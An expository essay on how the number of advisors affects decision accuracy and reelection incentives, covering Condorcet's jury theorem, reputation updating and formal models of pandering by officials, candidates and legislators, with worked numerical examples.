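# How the number of independent advisors affects accountability through reelection and the quality of decisions

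## The decision problem, the jury theorem and reelection

Under accountability through reelection, people who advise or decide for others keep their posts only if those others later approve of their performance. This suits work that outsiders cannot check while it is being done. A voter who cannot judge a trade treaty elects a representative who can. A drug regulator convenes a committee of physicians, a firm pays a team of forecasters, and a software developer may put one question to several AI models and act on the majority answer. In each case, someone later compares the advice with the outcome and decides whom to keep.

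More advisors bring more evidence, and mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that, under certain conditions, a majority of fallible people is far more reliable than any one of them. But advisors who hope to keep their positions also think about how they will look afterwards, and the presence of others giving the same kind of advice can change which recommendation is in their interest. A larger panel may therefore share less of its information, even though it has more.

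### Two options and a later judgement

In its simplest form, the problem has two options, exactly one of which is correct. An evaluator starts with a prior belief, which is a probability that the first option is correct. Each of n advisors has private evidence (economists call it a signal) pointing to one of the options, and each recommends an option. The option with more recommendations wins, and n is odd to rule out ties. Afterwards the evaluator judges the advisors and keeps or replaces each of them. This is usually called reelection when voters do it, but "retention" fits better for committees, forecasters and machines. The quantity of interest is the probability that the decision is correct.

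All of this assumes that one option is correct regardless of who recommends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that the facts that make an option correct must not depend on the group's size, deliberation or voting rule. A verdict on guilt easily meets this requirement. A presidential election may not, because voters could be choosing the candidate who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies their preferences, and these can be different candidates.

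Signal accuracy, q, is the probability that an advisor's private evidence points to the correct option. Report accuracy, p, is the probability that the advisor's recommendation is correct. The two are equal when advisors pass on their evidence, which Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, call voting "informatively" and which most of the literature on juries takes for granted. They differ when an advisor panders, recommending what the evaluator already believes in order to keep the position. If the evaluator's initial leaning is right six times in ten and three advisors with q = 0.9 all echo it, the majority is also right six times in ten, and adding a hundred more advisors of the same kind would not improve its accuracy.

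The prior also affects how much a majority should count for. If reports have accuracy 0.6, each recommendation beyond a tie multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An evaluator who begins 90% sure, at odds of nine to one, would need a margin of at least six contrary recommendations to change her mind, or seven on a panel with an odd number of advisors, where margins are always odd. Condorcet treated the two options as equally likely beforehand, which avoids this complication. With equal priors and equally accurate advisors, simple majority is the best possible voting rule.

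### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his result in 1785. Suppose that each of n advisors recommends the correct option with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then correct with probability

P(n, p) = Σ [n! / (h! (n − h)!)] pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

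Each term is the probability that exactly h advisors are right, and the sum runs over every h that makes a majority. By Condorcet's theorem, P(n, p) rises and tends to 1 as n increases through the odd numbers.

| Number of advisors | Majority accuracy, p = 0.6 | Majority accuracy, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

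The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Among n independent advisors, the share who are right has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that this share is one half or less is at most p(1 − p) / [n(p − 1/2)²]. For p = 0.6 the bound is 24/n. This is loose (at n = 101 the bound is about 24%, while the true error rate is about 2%), but it goes to zero as n grows, which is sufficient for the proof.

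Condorcet's contemporaries already had the law of large numbers. The novelty, as Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, points out, lay in the steady increase, whose proof he leaves to the reader as an exercise. One way to do it is to add advisors two at a time. Write n = 2m + 1. Two newcomers can change the decision only if the first n split as evenly as an odd number allows, m + 1 against m, and both newcomers side with the minority. They rescue a wrong decision when m of the original advisors are right and both newcomers are right too. They spoil a good one when m + 1 are right and both newcomers are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves

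P(n + 2, p) − P(n, p) = [n! / (m! (m + 1)!)] [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p lies between one half and 1. Going from one advisor to three at p = 0.6, for instance, gives 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, the step from 0.600 to 0.648 in the table.

When p is below one half, the factor 2p − 1 is negative, so every added pair of advisors makes the decision worse, and a large panel is almost certain to be wrong. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, calls the theorem a "double-edged sword" for this reason. He asks how likely the theorem's conclusion is when nobody knows the individual accuracies, and models them as draws from a distribution centred on one half. Then the probability that the majority becomes reliable as the panel grows without bound is zero, and if the distribution leans even slightly below one half, the majority almost surely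 ends up wrong. He argues that anyone who invokes the theorem needs positive evidence that the voters are competent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, give a reason to think persistent incompetence is unlikely, which is that people who discover they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements and become usually right. Romaniega Sancho doubts that real voters would do so, because people tend to overestimate how often they are right and can always find another justification for a vote. An evaluator with a record of past reports can discount or replace incompetent advisors even if they don't recognise their own failings, but the record must be long enough to tell p = 0.45 from p = 0.55.

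### Conditional independence

The proof multiplies the probabilities of separate errors, so it depends on independence as much as on competence. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that, given the truth, learning that one advisor erred does not change the probability that another did. The assumption is conditional on the truth because one option is often easier to recognise than the other. If jurors detect guilt more readily than innocence, learning that one juror was right makes guilt more probable, which in turn makes it more probable that the others were right. Their successes are therefore correlated even if they never speak to each other, and conditioning on the truth removes this source of correlation.

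Keeping advisors apart stops them from influencing one another, but two physicians who have never met can still rely on the same faulty laboratory test. If we hold the shared evidence fixed as well as the truth, independence becomes plausible again, but competence does not. A physician may be right far more often than wrong across all cases, yet most physicians will be wrong in the cases where the shared test misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the two premises, because each is plausible only on a reading that undermines the other.

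Dietrich and Spiekermann address this problem by letting accuracy vary from case to case, provided that it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Majority accuracy then still rises with the number of advisors, but towards a ceiling. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 90% of cases, where each advisor is right with probability 0.7, and misleading in the other 10%, where the probability is 0.3. A single advisor is right 66% of the time and a majority of eleven about 84%, but adding more advisors can never raise this above 90%, the probability that the evidence is sound. Panels of AI models make it especially important to know how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth.

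### Accuracy that changes with the number of advisors

Condorcet's theorem assumes that p, the probability that an advisor judges correctly, does not depend on the group's size, n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reasons for doubting this. Some bodies are too large to deliberate well, and members of a large, anonymous body may feel less responsible and put less effort into forming a judgement. But a second or third member may improve discussion and motivation. Individual accuracy may plausibly first rise with n and later fall. The best group size can then be larger than the size at which each member performs best, because pooling makes up for some individual loss, but it may well be finite. The wish for reelection is another reason for p to vary with n, whether through advisors' effort or through what they choose to report.

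So let every advisor's report accuracy be p(n). How fast can it fall before a larger panel stops being an advantage? The borderline case is

p(n) = 1/2 + c/√n, with c a positive constant.

If errors are still conditionally independent, the number of correct recommendations has mean n/2 + c√n and variance n p(n)(1 − p(n)) = n/4 − c², so its standard deviation is close to √n/2 for large n. The mean therefore exceeds the majority threshold of n/2 by c√n, or about 2c standard deviations. By the central limit theorem, majority accuracy tends to Φ(2c), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This limit is 0.84 for c = 1/2 and 0.98 for c = 1. Once n is large, adding advisors does not help. About a hundred advisors at 0.60 and about ten thousand at 0.51 are both right roughly 98% of the time.

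When the advantage over a coin toss shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the number of standard deviations grows without limit and the majority's accuracy tends to one. When it shrinks faster, the majority's accuracy falls towards one half, even though every advisor is still better than a coin toss. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) proves the general condition for independent voters whose accuracies may all differ. Provided that some fixed proportion of the voters are neither almost infallible nor almost always wrong, the majority's accuracy tends to one if and only if √n times the gap between average accuracy and one half tends to infinity. In one of the paper's examples, the i-th voter has accuracy 1/2 + 1/iʰ, with h positive and below one half. Accuracy falls towards one half with each new voter, but the majority's accuracy still tends to one.

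Berend and Paroush fix each voter's accuracy in advance, so n determines only how many of the voters take part. Their tools, Chebyshev's inequality and the central limit theorem, also work for a panel in which everyone's accuracy drops when a member is added, and the threshold is the same.

In large panels, individual accuracy can fall considerably before adding members stops improving decisions. Small panels, which include most actual committees, have less room for such a decline. For example, one advisor with p = 0.7 does better than five with p = 0.6, whose majority is right only 68% of the time. The five would need a p of about 0.61 each to match the single advisor.

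### Reputation and the decision to keep an advisor

The evaluator cannot see an advisor's ability. A reputation model describes what she can infer about it from the advisor's recommendations and, when she observes them, the outcomes. Suppose an advisor has either high ability and is right 80% of the time, or low ability and is right 50% of the time, and the evaluator initially thinks the two are equally likely. The advisor's reputation is the probability the evaluator currently assigns to high ability, which here starts at one half.

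Suppose she learns that a report was correct. A high-ability advisor would have produced it with probability 0.8 and a low-ability one with probability 0.5, so by Bayes' rule the new reputation is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.615.

A high-ability advisor gives a wrong report with probability 0.2 and a low-ability advisor with probability 0.5, so a wrong report lowers reputation to 0.10/0.35 ≈ 0.286. This loss is nearly twice the gain from a correct report, because errors are rare among high-ability advisors and therefore more informative. Each correct report multiplies the odds that the advisor has high ability by 1.6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.4, so one mistake cancels almost exactly two successes. Before the report, the expected change in reputation is still zero because correct reports are more common: 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.5.

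If the evaluator keeps an advisor only when their reputation is at least as high as that of an untried replacement, an advisor stays if their first report is right and is replaced if it is wrong. A newcomer is right with probability 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5, while an advisor who has survived one round is right with probability 0.68. Averaged over survivors and replacements, the accuracy of the post rises from 0.65 to about 0.67. The gain is modest, but the evaluator can repeat the judgement.

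The calculation assumes that advisors report their evidence and that the evaluator learns the truth before she has to choose. Dropping either assumption changes what a good reputation shows. An evaluator who must choose before she learns the truth can compare a report only with her own belief or with the other reports, and advisors who foresee this have a reason to match their reports to whichever she will use.

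An advisor who wants to stay in office cares how the report will look to the evaluator, even when the report has no chance of changing the decision. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) studies a different motive. Its voters all want the correct outcome but may still vote against their own evidence, because a vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and such a split is itself evidence.

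### Information, incentive and selection effects

Increasing the number of advisors, n, can change the quality of decisions through three channels. The information effect is the change that comes from having more reports while each advisor behaves as before. Condorcet's theorem concerns only this effect. The incentive effect is the change that occurs because advisors report differently, or work more or less hard, when there are more of them. The selection effect occurs because the number of advisors changes which of them the evaluator keeps, so it appears in later decisions.

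In the earlier example, one advisor with accuracy 0.7 is replaced by five with accuracy 0.6. If the five had kept the accuracy of the one, their majority would have been right with probability 0.837, so the information effect is a gain of 0.137. The drop in individual accuracy lowers that probability to 0.683, which is an incentive effect of −0.154 if weaker effort or less candid reporting caused the drop. These two large effects nearly offset each other, leaving a net loss of 0.017, so someone who compared only 0.7 with 0.683 would wrongly conclude that the number of advisors hardly matters.

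The selection effect depends on what the evaluator can observe. If she sees each report and later learns the truth, she can judge every advisor separately, and each one's reputation moves to 0.615 or 0.286 regardless of the panel's size. If she sees only whether the panel's decision was correct, a correct decision raises each member's reputation to 0.548 in a panel of three advisors of the kind just described, but only to 0.514, barely above the starting point, in a panel of eleven. The increase is smaller in the larger panel because the other members will usually reach the right answer even if one member has low ability. In this second case, a larger panel makes better decisions today, but the evaluator learns less about whom to keep.

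That loss matters because the composition of a panel can be as important as its size. Romaniega Sancho repeats an example with two advisors who are each right with probability 0.9 and three who are each right with probability 0.6. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the better advisors alone. Giving each of the two experts three times the weight of each weaker advisor raises the figure to 92.7%, since the weaker three then decide only when the experts disagree. An evaluator who knows which advisors are good can therefore gain even from adding mediocre ones, but she needs individual records to tell them apart.

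## One elected official, and two informed candidates for one office

With a single advisor there is no majority to outvote a mistake, so everything depends on whether the advisor uses the evidence. Suppose voters think that one of two policies, the popular one, is right with probability 0.6. They have elected an official whose private evidence is right with probability 0.75. When that evidence points to the unpopular policy, the unpopular policy is right with probability

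(0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.30/0.45 = 2/3.

When the evidence points to the popular policy, that policy is right with probability 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82. The official therefore serves voters best by following the evidence either way, and is then right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for an official who always panders.

### Reelection against a challenger

In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of when an official will do this. Shotts explained to Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, that the temptation is greatest in a close race and shortly before an election.

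The model has two periods with an election in between. In the first period, an official of high or low ability sees private evidence and chooses a policy. Before the election, voters learn with some probability r whether the choice was right. They vote for whichever candidate has the higher reputation, the official or the challenger. Nobody faces an election after the second period, so the winner has no further reason to pander.

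To put numbers on this, let officials know their own ability. Those of high ability always know the right policy, those of low ability have the 0.75 evidence of the example, and voters initially think the two types equally likely. If every official follows the evidence, Bayes' rule gives these reputations:

| What voters know at the election | Official's reputation |
|---|---|
| The choice was right | 0.571 |
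| The choice was popular, result unknown | 0.522 |
| The choice was unpopular, result unknown | 0.471 |
| The choice was wrong | 0 |

An unpopular choice lowers the official's reputation even though it may well be right. The popular policy is right more often, so mistaken evidence points away from it more often than towards it. Low-ability officials choose the unpopular policy 45% of the time, compared with 40% for high-ability officials.

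The official's behaviour now depends on the challenger's reputation. If it is below 0.471, voters will keep the official unless they learn that the choice was wrong, and the official minimises that risk by following the evidence. If it is between 0.522 and 0.571, voters will keep the official only if they learn that the choice was right, so the official again does best by following the evidence. If it is between 0.471 and 0.522, voters will keep an official who made the popular choice unless they learn that it was wrong, but will keep one who made the unpopular choice only if they learn that it was right. Shotts and Scott Ashworth, whose later work Snyder (2011) describes, call this an "asymmetric burden of proof".

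A low-ability official with evidence for the unpopular policy wins reelection with probability r × 2/3 by following that evidence. An official who chooses the popular policy instead wins with probability 1 − r × 2/3, losing only if the policy is wrong (probability 2/3) and voters find out (probability r). Following the evidence therefore gives at least as good a chance of reelection only if r is at least 3/4. For a high-ability official, who is certain which policy is right, r needs to be only 1/2. Newly elected officials are more likely to meet these thresholds than those near the end of a term, because results have more time to appear.

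These calculations hold the voters' inferences fixed, but voters may anticipate pandering. If only low-ability officials pandered, and always did so, anyone who chose the unpopular policy would have to be of high ability. Voters would reward that choice, and low-ability officials would start to imitate it. With a challenger of equal reputation and r below 3/4, low-ability officials end up choosing the popular policy in one in nine of the cases where their signal favours the unpopular one. Both types then choose the popular policy 60% of the time, so voters learn nothing about ability from an unexplained choice. Low-ability officials are right about 73% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would achieve by always following their signals.

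The fall to 60% happens only if high-ability officials pander too. If voters treat any unproven unpopular choice as a sign of incompetence, and r is below one half, even an official who knows the answer does better by concealing it. Then nobody makes an unpopular choice, so voters never find out that their suspicion was unfounded.

Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found that an official may have an electoral reason to choose a policy that is both unpopular and against the evidence. In the example, this can happen when voters learn the results of one policy much sooner than those of the other. An official with a large enough lead will lose only if voters learn before the election that the chosen policy was wrong. When the evidence favors the popular policy, that policy is wrong with probability 0.18 and the unpopular one with probability 0.82. The official is then less likely to lose by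 choosing the unpopular policy if voters are more than 4.5 times as likely to learn the popular policy's result before the election. Voters who expect this will think less of unpopular choices, so the official needs a large lead to be reelected after making one.

### Evidence of pandering, and the role of the press

Officials rarely leave a record of what they privately believed, so there are few clear cases. Snyder recounts one that Shotts has used. In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, proposed a law requiring state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university staff. He was facing a difficult reelection campaign, and polls showed that voters favoured anti-Communist legislation. His later writings show that he thought the law was likely to be ineffective and contrary to the spirit of the First Amendment.

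Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, presidents whose approval ratings were well above or well below average were most inclined to take unpopular positions, which fits the model's prediction about close races. But data on proposals and polls cannot show what a president privately thought, so they cannot distinguish a president who agrees with the public from one who panders to it.

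A critical press should help by raising r, and Ashworth and Shotts found that it usually does. Snyder reports an exception, because even unbiased commentators make mistakes. Suppose no results will appear before the election and the challenger's reputation is 0.42. Without commentators, the official in the example is safe after either choice and has no reason to pander. If commentators judge the policy correctly 70% of the time, their criticism lowers the official's reputation to 0.47 after a popular choice, which is still enough to win, but to 0.38 after an unpopular one. An official who follows evidence for the unpopular policy then has a 43% chance of being criticized and losing office. The official would be freer to follow the evidence if the press objected only to overwhelmingly clear errors, a result that surprised Ashworth and Shotts.

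### Officials whom voters cannot remove

If elections distort an official's choices, one remedy is to abolish them for that office. *The Politician and the Judge*, by Maskin and Tirole, compares an official who must stand for reelection (a "politician") with one who stays in office regardless (a "judge") and with a referendum. In the model, officials always know which policy is right, but voters are unsure whether an official shares their preferences. Officials want to stay in office, and they also want a legacy, which means being the one who carries out the policy they prefer.

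In this example, 80% of officials share the voters' preferences, and the other 20%, when left to themselves, always choose the policy that is wrong for voters. The popular policy is again right with probability 0.6, and there is one decision before the election and one after.

| Who decides | Expected right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| Judge | 1.60 |
| Politician who cares mostly about office, results unknown | 1.40 |
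| Politician who cares mostly about legacy, results unknown | 1.63 |
| Politician who cares mostly about office, results usually known | 1.80 |

A politician who badly wants to stay in office panders if voters won't learn the results of the first decision before the election. That decision is then as good as a referendum's and the second is as good as a judge's, so their combined quality is halfway between the two alternatives and never the best of the three. Voters should decide for themselves if popular opinion is right more often than officials are trustworthy, and appoint a judge otherwise.

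When politicians care more about their legacy than about staying in office, they do what they prefer, and voters can learn something about them from it. Officials who share voters' preferences are more likely to make popular choices, so voters keep those who do and replace the rest. In the illustration, this raises the accuracy of the second decision from 0.80 to 0.83. It is a crude way to select officials, because nearly three quarters of those dismissed for an unpopular choice had made the right one. Maskin and Tirole infer that politicians are better than judges for decisions important enough that legacy outweighs staying in office, although a referendum may still be better than either.

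Elections help most in the last row of the table, where voters will probably learn the result and even an official with bad motives chooses correctly in order to stay in office. The whole gain comes from this better behaviour in the first period. Because good and bad officials behave alike before the election, voters cannot tell whom to remove, and the second decision is right only 80% of the time. Maskin and Tirole find that when the chance of discovery is moderate, officials with bad motives sometimes pander, while good officials follow their own preferences. This is an improvement, since a bad official is right 60% of the time when pandering and would otherwise always be wrong.

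So a judge does better than a politician when officials care greatly about their jobs and voters seldom see results in time. Maskin and Tirole add that judges are better suited to technical questions, because a politician who expects to choose the popular policy anyway has little reason to spend effort finding out which one is right. They also prefer judges where a majority is likely to oppress a minority, though in such cases "the right policy" no longer means the one that most voters would want if they were fully informed.

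There is some evidence that the threat of removal changes behaviour. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face reelection. Among states that appoint their judges, those with life terms had the fewest. Besley and Payne attribute the difference to incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. The number of charges does not show which courts decide more cases correctly.

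### A second candidate with private evidence

Competition for the office seems a natural way to get more information while keeping elections. Suppose two candidates each have independent evidence that is right 75% of the time. Each promises a policy, and the winner carries out that promise. If both candidates followed their evidence, voters would get the policy the candidates agreed on. When the candidates disagreed, their evidence would cancel out, so voters would elect the one who promised the popular policy. The decision would be right 78.75% of the time, compared with 75% for one honest official.

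Neither candidate would go along with this. A candidate with evidence for the unpopular policy wins about 29% of the time by proposing it, because they can win only if their rival proposes it too, and even then the two split the vote. Switching to the popular policy would raise that to about 79%. Paul Heidhues and Johan Lagerlöf described this incentive to pander in 2003. If both candidates pander, accuracy falls to 60%. The second candidate's evidence would add 3.75 percentage points to accuracy, but pandering removes 18.75.

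With only two policies, a candidate who has evidence against popular opinion can misreport it only by moving towards that opinion. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2012), in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, study candidates who can choose any point on a line, such as a tax rate, and find that they may instead be tempted to move away from popular opinion. In their main example, the best policy θ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and each candidate sees θ plus normally distributed noise. Voters' loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and θ.

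Suppose θ and the noise both have variance 1. A candidate who sees 6 should discount it by half, because part of it is probably noise, and propose 3. If the rival sees 3, the rival's honest proposal is 1.5. Someone who knew both numbers would have more reason to trust them and would discount them less. The best estimate is then (6 + 3)/3 = 3, so voters elect the candidate who proposed 3. In general, voters prefer whichever honest proposal is further from zero, which gives each candidate a reason to exaggerate. Kartik and colleagues call this exaggeration "anti-pandering".

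The exaggeration stops when each candidate proposes two thirds of the number observed instead of half. The proposals in the example become 4 and 2, and the voters' best estimate is still 3, halfway between them, so voters are indifferent and the election is a coin toss. Because the same is true for every other pair of proposals, neither candidate can gain by changing their proposal.

| Outcome, with both variances equal to 1 | Expected squared error |
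|---|---|
| Both candidates ignore their evidence | 1.00 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.56 |
| One honest candidate always wins | 0.50 |
| A policymaker uses both pieces of evidence | 0.33 |

Two competing candidates who exaggerate their evidence help voters more than two who ignore it, but less than one who reports it honestly. Kartik and colleagues also show that some pandering would help voters if candidates could be induced to do it. When candidates are honest, the winner tends to be the one with the more extreme evidence, which probably has the larger error. A slightly more moderate proposal would correct for this but lose votes.

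### The bound on what a second candidate can add

These examples illustrate a general limit. Let v\*(A) be the voters' expected welfare if candidate A always won and chose the best policy given A's evidence alone, and define v\*(B) in the same way. Kartik and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone,

voters' welfare ≤ max{v\*(A), v\*(B)}.

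Having two equally well-informed candidates therefore helps voters no more than having one who is honest. In the two-policy example, competition cannot raise accuracy above 0.75, although the evidence would allow 0.7875.

The proof starts from the fact that one candidate's gain in the chance of winning is the other's loss. Candidates learn from private evidence about the best policy and what the rival may propose, but this evidence doesn't change how much they want to win. In such a contest, each candidate can guarantee a minimum chance of winning no matter what the rival knows. Therefore, every proposal a candidate might make in equilibrium offers the same expected chance of winning, whatever evidence the candidate has.

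A proposal could still do well against some rival proposals and badly against others. To rule this out, Kartik and colleagues assume that each candidate's evidence is informative enough about the other's that no such pattern of wins and losses could give a candidate the same average chance of winning after every possible observation. Evidence about the same underlying question usually meets this condition, but statistically independent observations do not. When the condition holds, and setting aside some mixed strategies that need a separate argument, the chance of winning cannot depend on either proposal. Either one candidate always wins, or both win with fixed probabilities and voters are always indifferent between them. In both cases voters do as well as they would by always electing the same candidate.

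Voters can reach the bound in an equilibrium where the better-informed candidate follows the evidence and always wins, while the rival proposes whatever seemed best at the outset. Announcing a voting rule in advance would not let voters exceed the bound, because the candidates compete for a single prize under any rule. The result is therefore also relevant to a manager choosing between two rival proposals.

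The order of moves matters more. If candidate B can see A's proposal before making one, B may infer A's evidence, combine it with B's own and propose the best policy given both. Kartik and colleagues show that the decision can then reflect all the information, though the same game also has equilibria in which it does not. The bound can also fail when candidates care about policy as well as office, but if they care about policy only slightly, it still holds approximately under suitable technical conditions.

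### Candidates facing informed voters

Kartik and colleagues assume that voters have no information that the candidates lack. When some voters have evidence of their own, a candidate who knows the right policy can expect support for it, so a candidate's private evidence affects the chance of winning with a given proposal. *Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Prato and Wolton 2017) examines this case with two policies. Each candidate and each voter either knows which policy is right or has no private evidence. Candidates want the right policy to be adopted but also value holding office.

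If the candidates propose different policies and the electorate is large, the informed voters almost certainly elect the candidate with the right policy. Voters have no such choice if both candidates propose the same wrong policy. Informed candidates have no reason to propose it, since it would lose them votes and produce a policy they dislike, so the risk depends on what uninformed candidates propose. To guarantee voters a choice, one candidate would have to offer the unpopular policy when uninformed while the other offered the popular one.

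Let w be the weight a candidate puts on office as against policy, a the probability that the unpopular policy is right, and k the probability that a candidate is informed. In a very large electorate, the payoffs in Prato and Wolton's model make an uninformed candidate willing to offer the unpopular policy only if

w(1/2 − a) ≤ (1 − w) a (1 − k).

The left side is the electoral gain from switching to the popular policy. The right side is the harm to policy, which occurs only if the unpopular policy was right and the rival is also uninformed. With a = 0.4 and k = 0.5, the condition holds when w is at most 2/3. An uninformed candidate who cares only about office will never offer the unpopular policy.

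Above that limit, uninformed candidates conform. The decision is wrong whenever both are uninformed and the unpopular policy is right, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Accuracy stays near 90% even with millions of voters, because they cannot elect a policy that neither candidate proposed. A single candidate of the same kind would be right only 80% of the time.

Prato and Wolton find that a third candidate can make conformism worse. An uninformed candidate risks less harm by copying popular opinion when someone else may supply the right policy. If running is costly, everyone may also wait for someone else to run. Their argument assumes that each voter picks a candidate at random when the proposals are identical, and they acknowledge that their main conclusion fails if voters can coordinate. They regard coordination as fragile because any small preference unrelated to policy would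 break it.

### Many voters judging one official

*Accountability with large electorates* (Aytimur and Bruns, 2016) models one incumbent but a very large electorate. The incumbent chooses how hard to work, and performance is the sum of effort and talent. Each voter has only a vague, independent impression of that performance and votes for the incumbent if they estimate that the incumbent is at least as talented as the average challenger.

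Vague impressions ought to weaken the incentive to work, since a voter who distrusts an impression hardly changes their opinion because of it. But the incumbent needs a majority, and in a large electorate the errors of individual voters cancel out. The median voter's impression equals the incumbent's true performance. Aytimur and Bruns show that the incumbent works up to the point where

c′(e) = φ(0) √τ R.

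Here c′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, R is the value of holding office, φ(0) ≈ 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre, and τ is the inverse of the variance of talent among politicians. The accuracy of the voters' impressions does not appear in the formula.

Suppose voters trust their impressions so little that an extra unit of performance moves their estimate of the incumbent's talent by only 0.01. The incumbent's uncertainty about the median opinion shrinks by the same factor, so the extra unit is as likely to turn defeat into victory as it would be if voters were perfectly informed. If only one such voter decided the election, that voter's random error would add to the incumbent's uncertainty, and the return on effort would be a tenth as large. A large, poorly informed electorate therefore disciplines the incumbent as well as one perfectly informed observer would.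 It also selects well, because incumbents win reelection only if their talent is at least average.

Like Condorcet's theorem, the result depends on voters making independent errors, and public information gives them all a common error. Aytimur and Bruns find that public information reduces the incumbent's effort when voters are fairly evenly divided between the parties. It increases effort when one side has a large ideological advantage, because the incumbent can no longer be sure who will win.

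Effort is always good for voters in this model, so the incumbent has no opportunity to pander. A large electorate is less reliably helpful when the official must choose between a popular and an unpopular policy. Suppose the official in the first example faces a challenger of equal reputation, and each voter forms an independent impression of whether the policy worked. If these impressions are right 55% of the time, even a voter with a good impression of an unpopular policy puts the official's reputation at 0.486 and votes for the challenger. The combined impressions of a million such voters would show almost for certain whether the policy worked, but they all vote the same way regardless. Once impressions are right more than 60% of the time, which is the strength of the initial belief in the popular policy, each voter follows their own impression. The majority then almost always keeps the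 official if the choice was right and removes the official if it was wrong, which gives the official a strong incentive to follow the evidence.

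## A legislature whose members answer to separate voters

Members of legislatures, cabinets and councils make many decisions jointly and are often elected by different voters. In *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, Gibbs (2023) studies what happens to pandering when several politicians make a decision together.

In the model, each politician is accountable to a separate constituency and has private evidence about which policy will bring the outcomes citizens value. The politicians deliberate in private before selecting a policy. Because voters don't see the deliberation, a politician panders by misreporting the evidence to colleagues so that they adopt the popular policy. Gibbs finds that politicians have an electoral incentive to do this under certain conditions, but that the incentive weakens as the number of politicians grows. In a larger group, more members share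 responsibility for the policy, so each has less to gain at the next election from making it popular. The incentive effect of adding members therefore reinforces the information effect.

### How shared responsibility weakens the temptation

The officials from the earlier example of a single officeholder can illustrate the mechanism. Half have high ability and always know the right policy, and the rest have evidence that is right 75% of the time. The popular policy is right with probability 0.6. An odd number of officials now vote behind closed doors and the majority decides. Voters see which policy won, but not who supported it, and no results appear before the election. If every official votes on the evidence, each one's reputation moves from 0.5 as follows:

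| Members | Reputation after a popular policy | Reputation after an unpopular policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.493 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.004 |

In a body of five, voters can learn almost nothing about any one member from the policy, because the other four would usually have reached the same decision however that member voted.

A low-ability member may have evidence that favours the unpopular policy. The member's vote matters only when the others are evenly split. Such a split is equally likely whichever policy is right, so the unpopular policy is still right with probability 2/3 when the split occurs. Switching to the popular policy then raises the member's reputation by the difference in the table and lowers the chance of a right decision from 2/3 to 1/3. When the others are not split, switching changes neither, so the probability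 of a split does not affect the comparison.

Suppose that each point of reputation adds one point to the chance of reelection. The member then votes honestly if a right policy is worth at least three times the difference in the table, as a fraction of the value of a seat. This threshold is 15% of the seat's value for a lone official, 3.4% in a body of three and 1.1% in a body of five. In this example, a politician who cared only about keeping the seat would pander in a body of any size.

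The calculation assumes that voters spread credit and blame evenly. Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2014) point out that people often have to assign responsibility within a group without knowing who had the most influence, for instance because they cannot observe parts of the process. If voters hold only the chair responsible for the group's decisions, the chair's figure is the same 15% as the lone official's, however many members the group has.

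### Why the deliberation has to be private

Suppose each constituency sees how its own member voted and judges the member by that vote alone. Voting for the popular option gains the member 0.051 in reputation, regardless of the size of the body or whether the vote is decisive. The vote still harms policy only when the other members split evenly, which has probability 0.22 in a body of three and 0.07 in a body of five. A low-ability member will therefore vote honestly only if a right policy is worth at least 70% of a seat in the body of three, and more than two seats in the body of five. With public votes, adding members makes pandering more tempting, because each vote is less likely to affect policy but has the same effect on the member's reputation.

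Members also face pressure to conform when voters compare all the votes. In the three-member legislature, a member who supports the unpopular policy while both colleagues support the popular one is left with a reputation of about 0.05, because the two opposing votes make it very likely that the dissenter was wrong. A member who expects to be the only dissenter has a strong reason to join the others, and expert advisors who fear blame face a similar temptation.

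*Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes situations in which effective accountability backfires, and public votes in a large legislature can be one of them. But secret votes weaken selection, as with any panel judged only by its joint decisions. When voters learn that a policy was right, a lone official's reputation rises to 0.571, while that of a member of a body of five rises only to 0.505. A wrong policy would lower the member's reputation to 0.22, but an honest body of five chooses a wrong policy less than 2% of the time.

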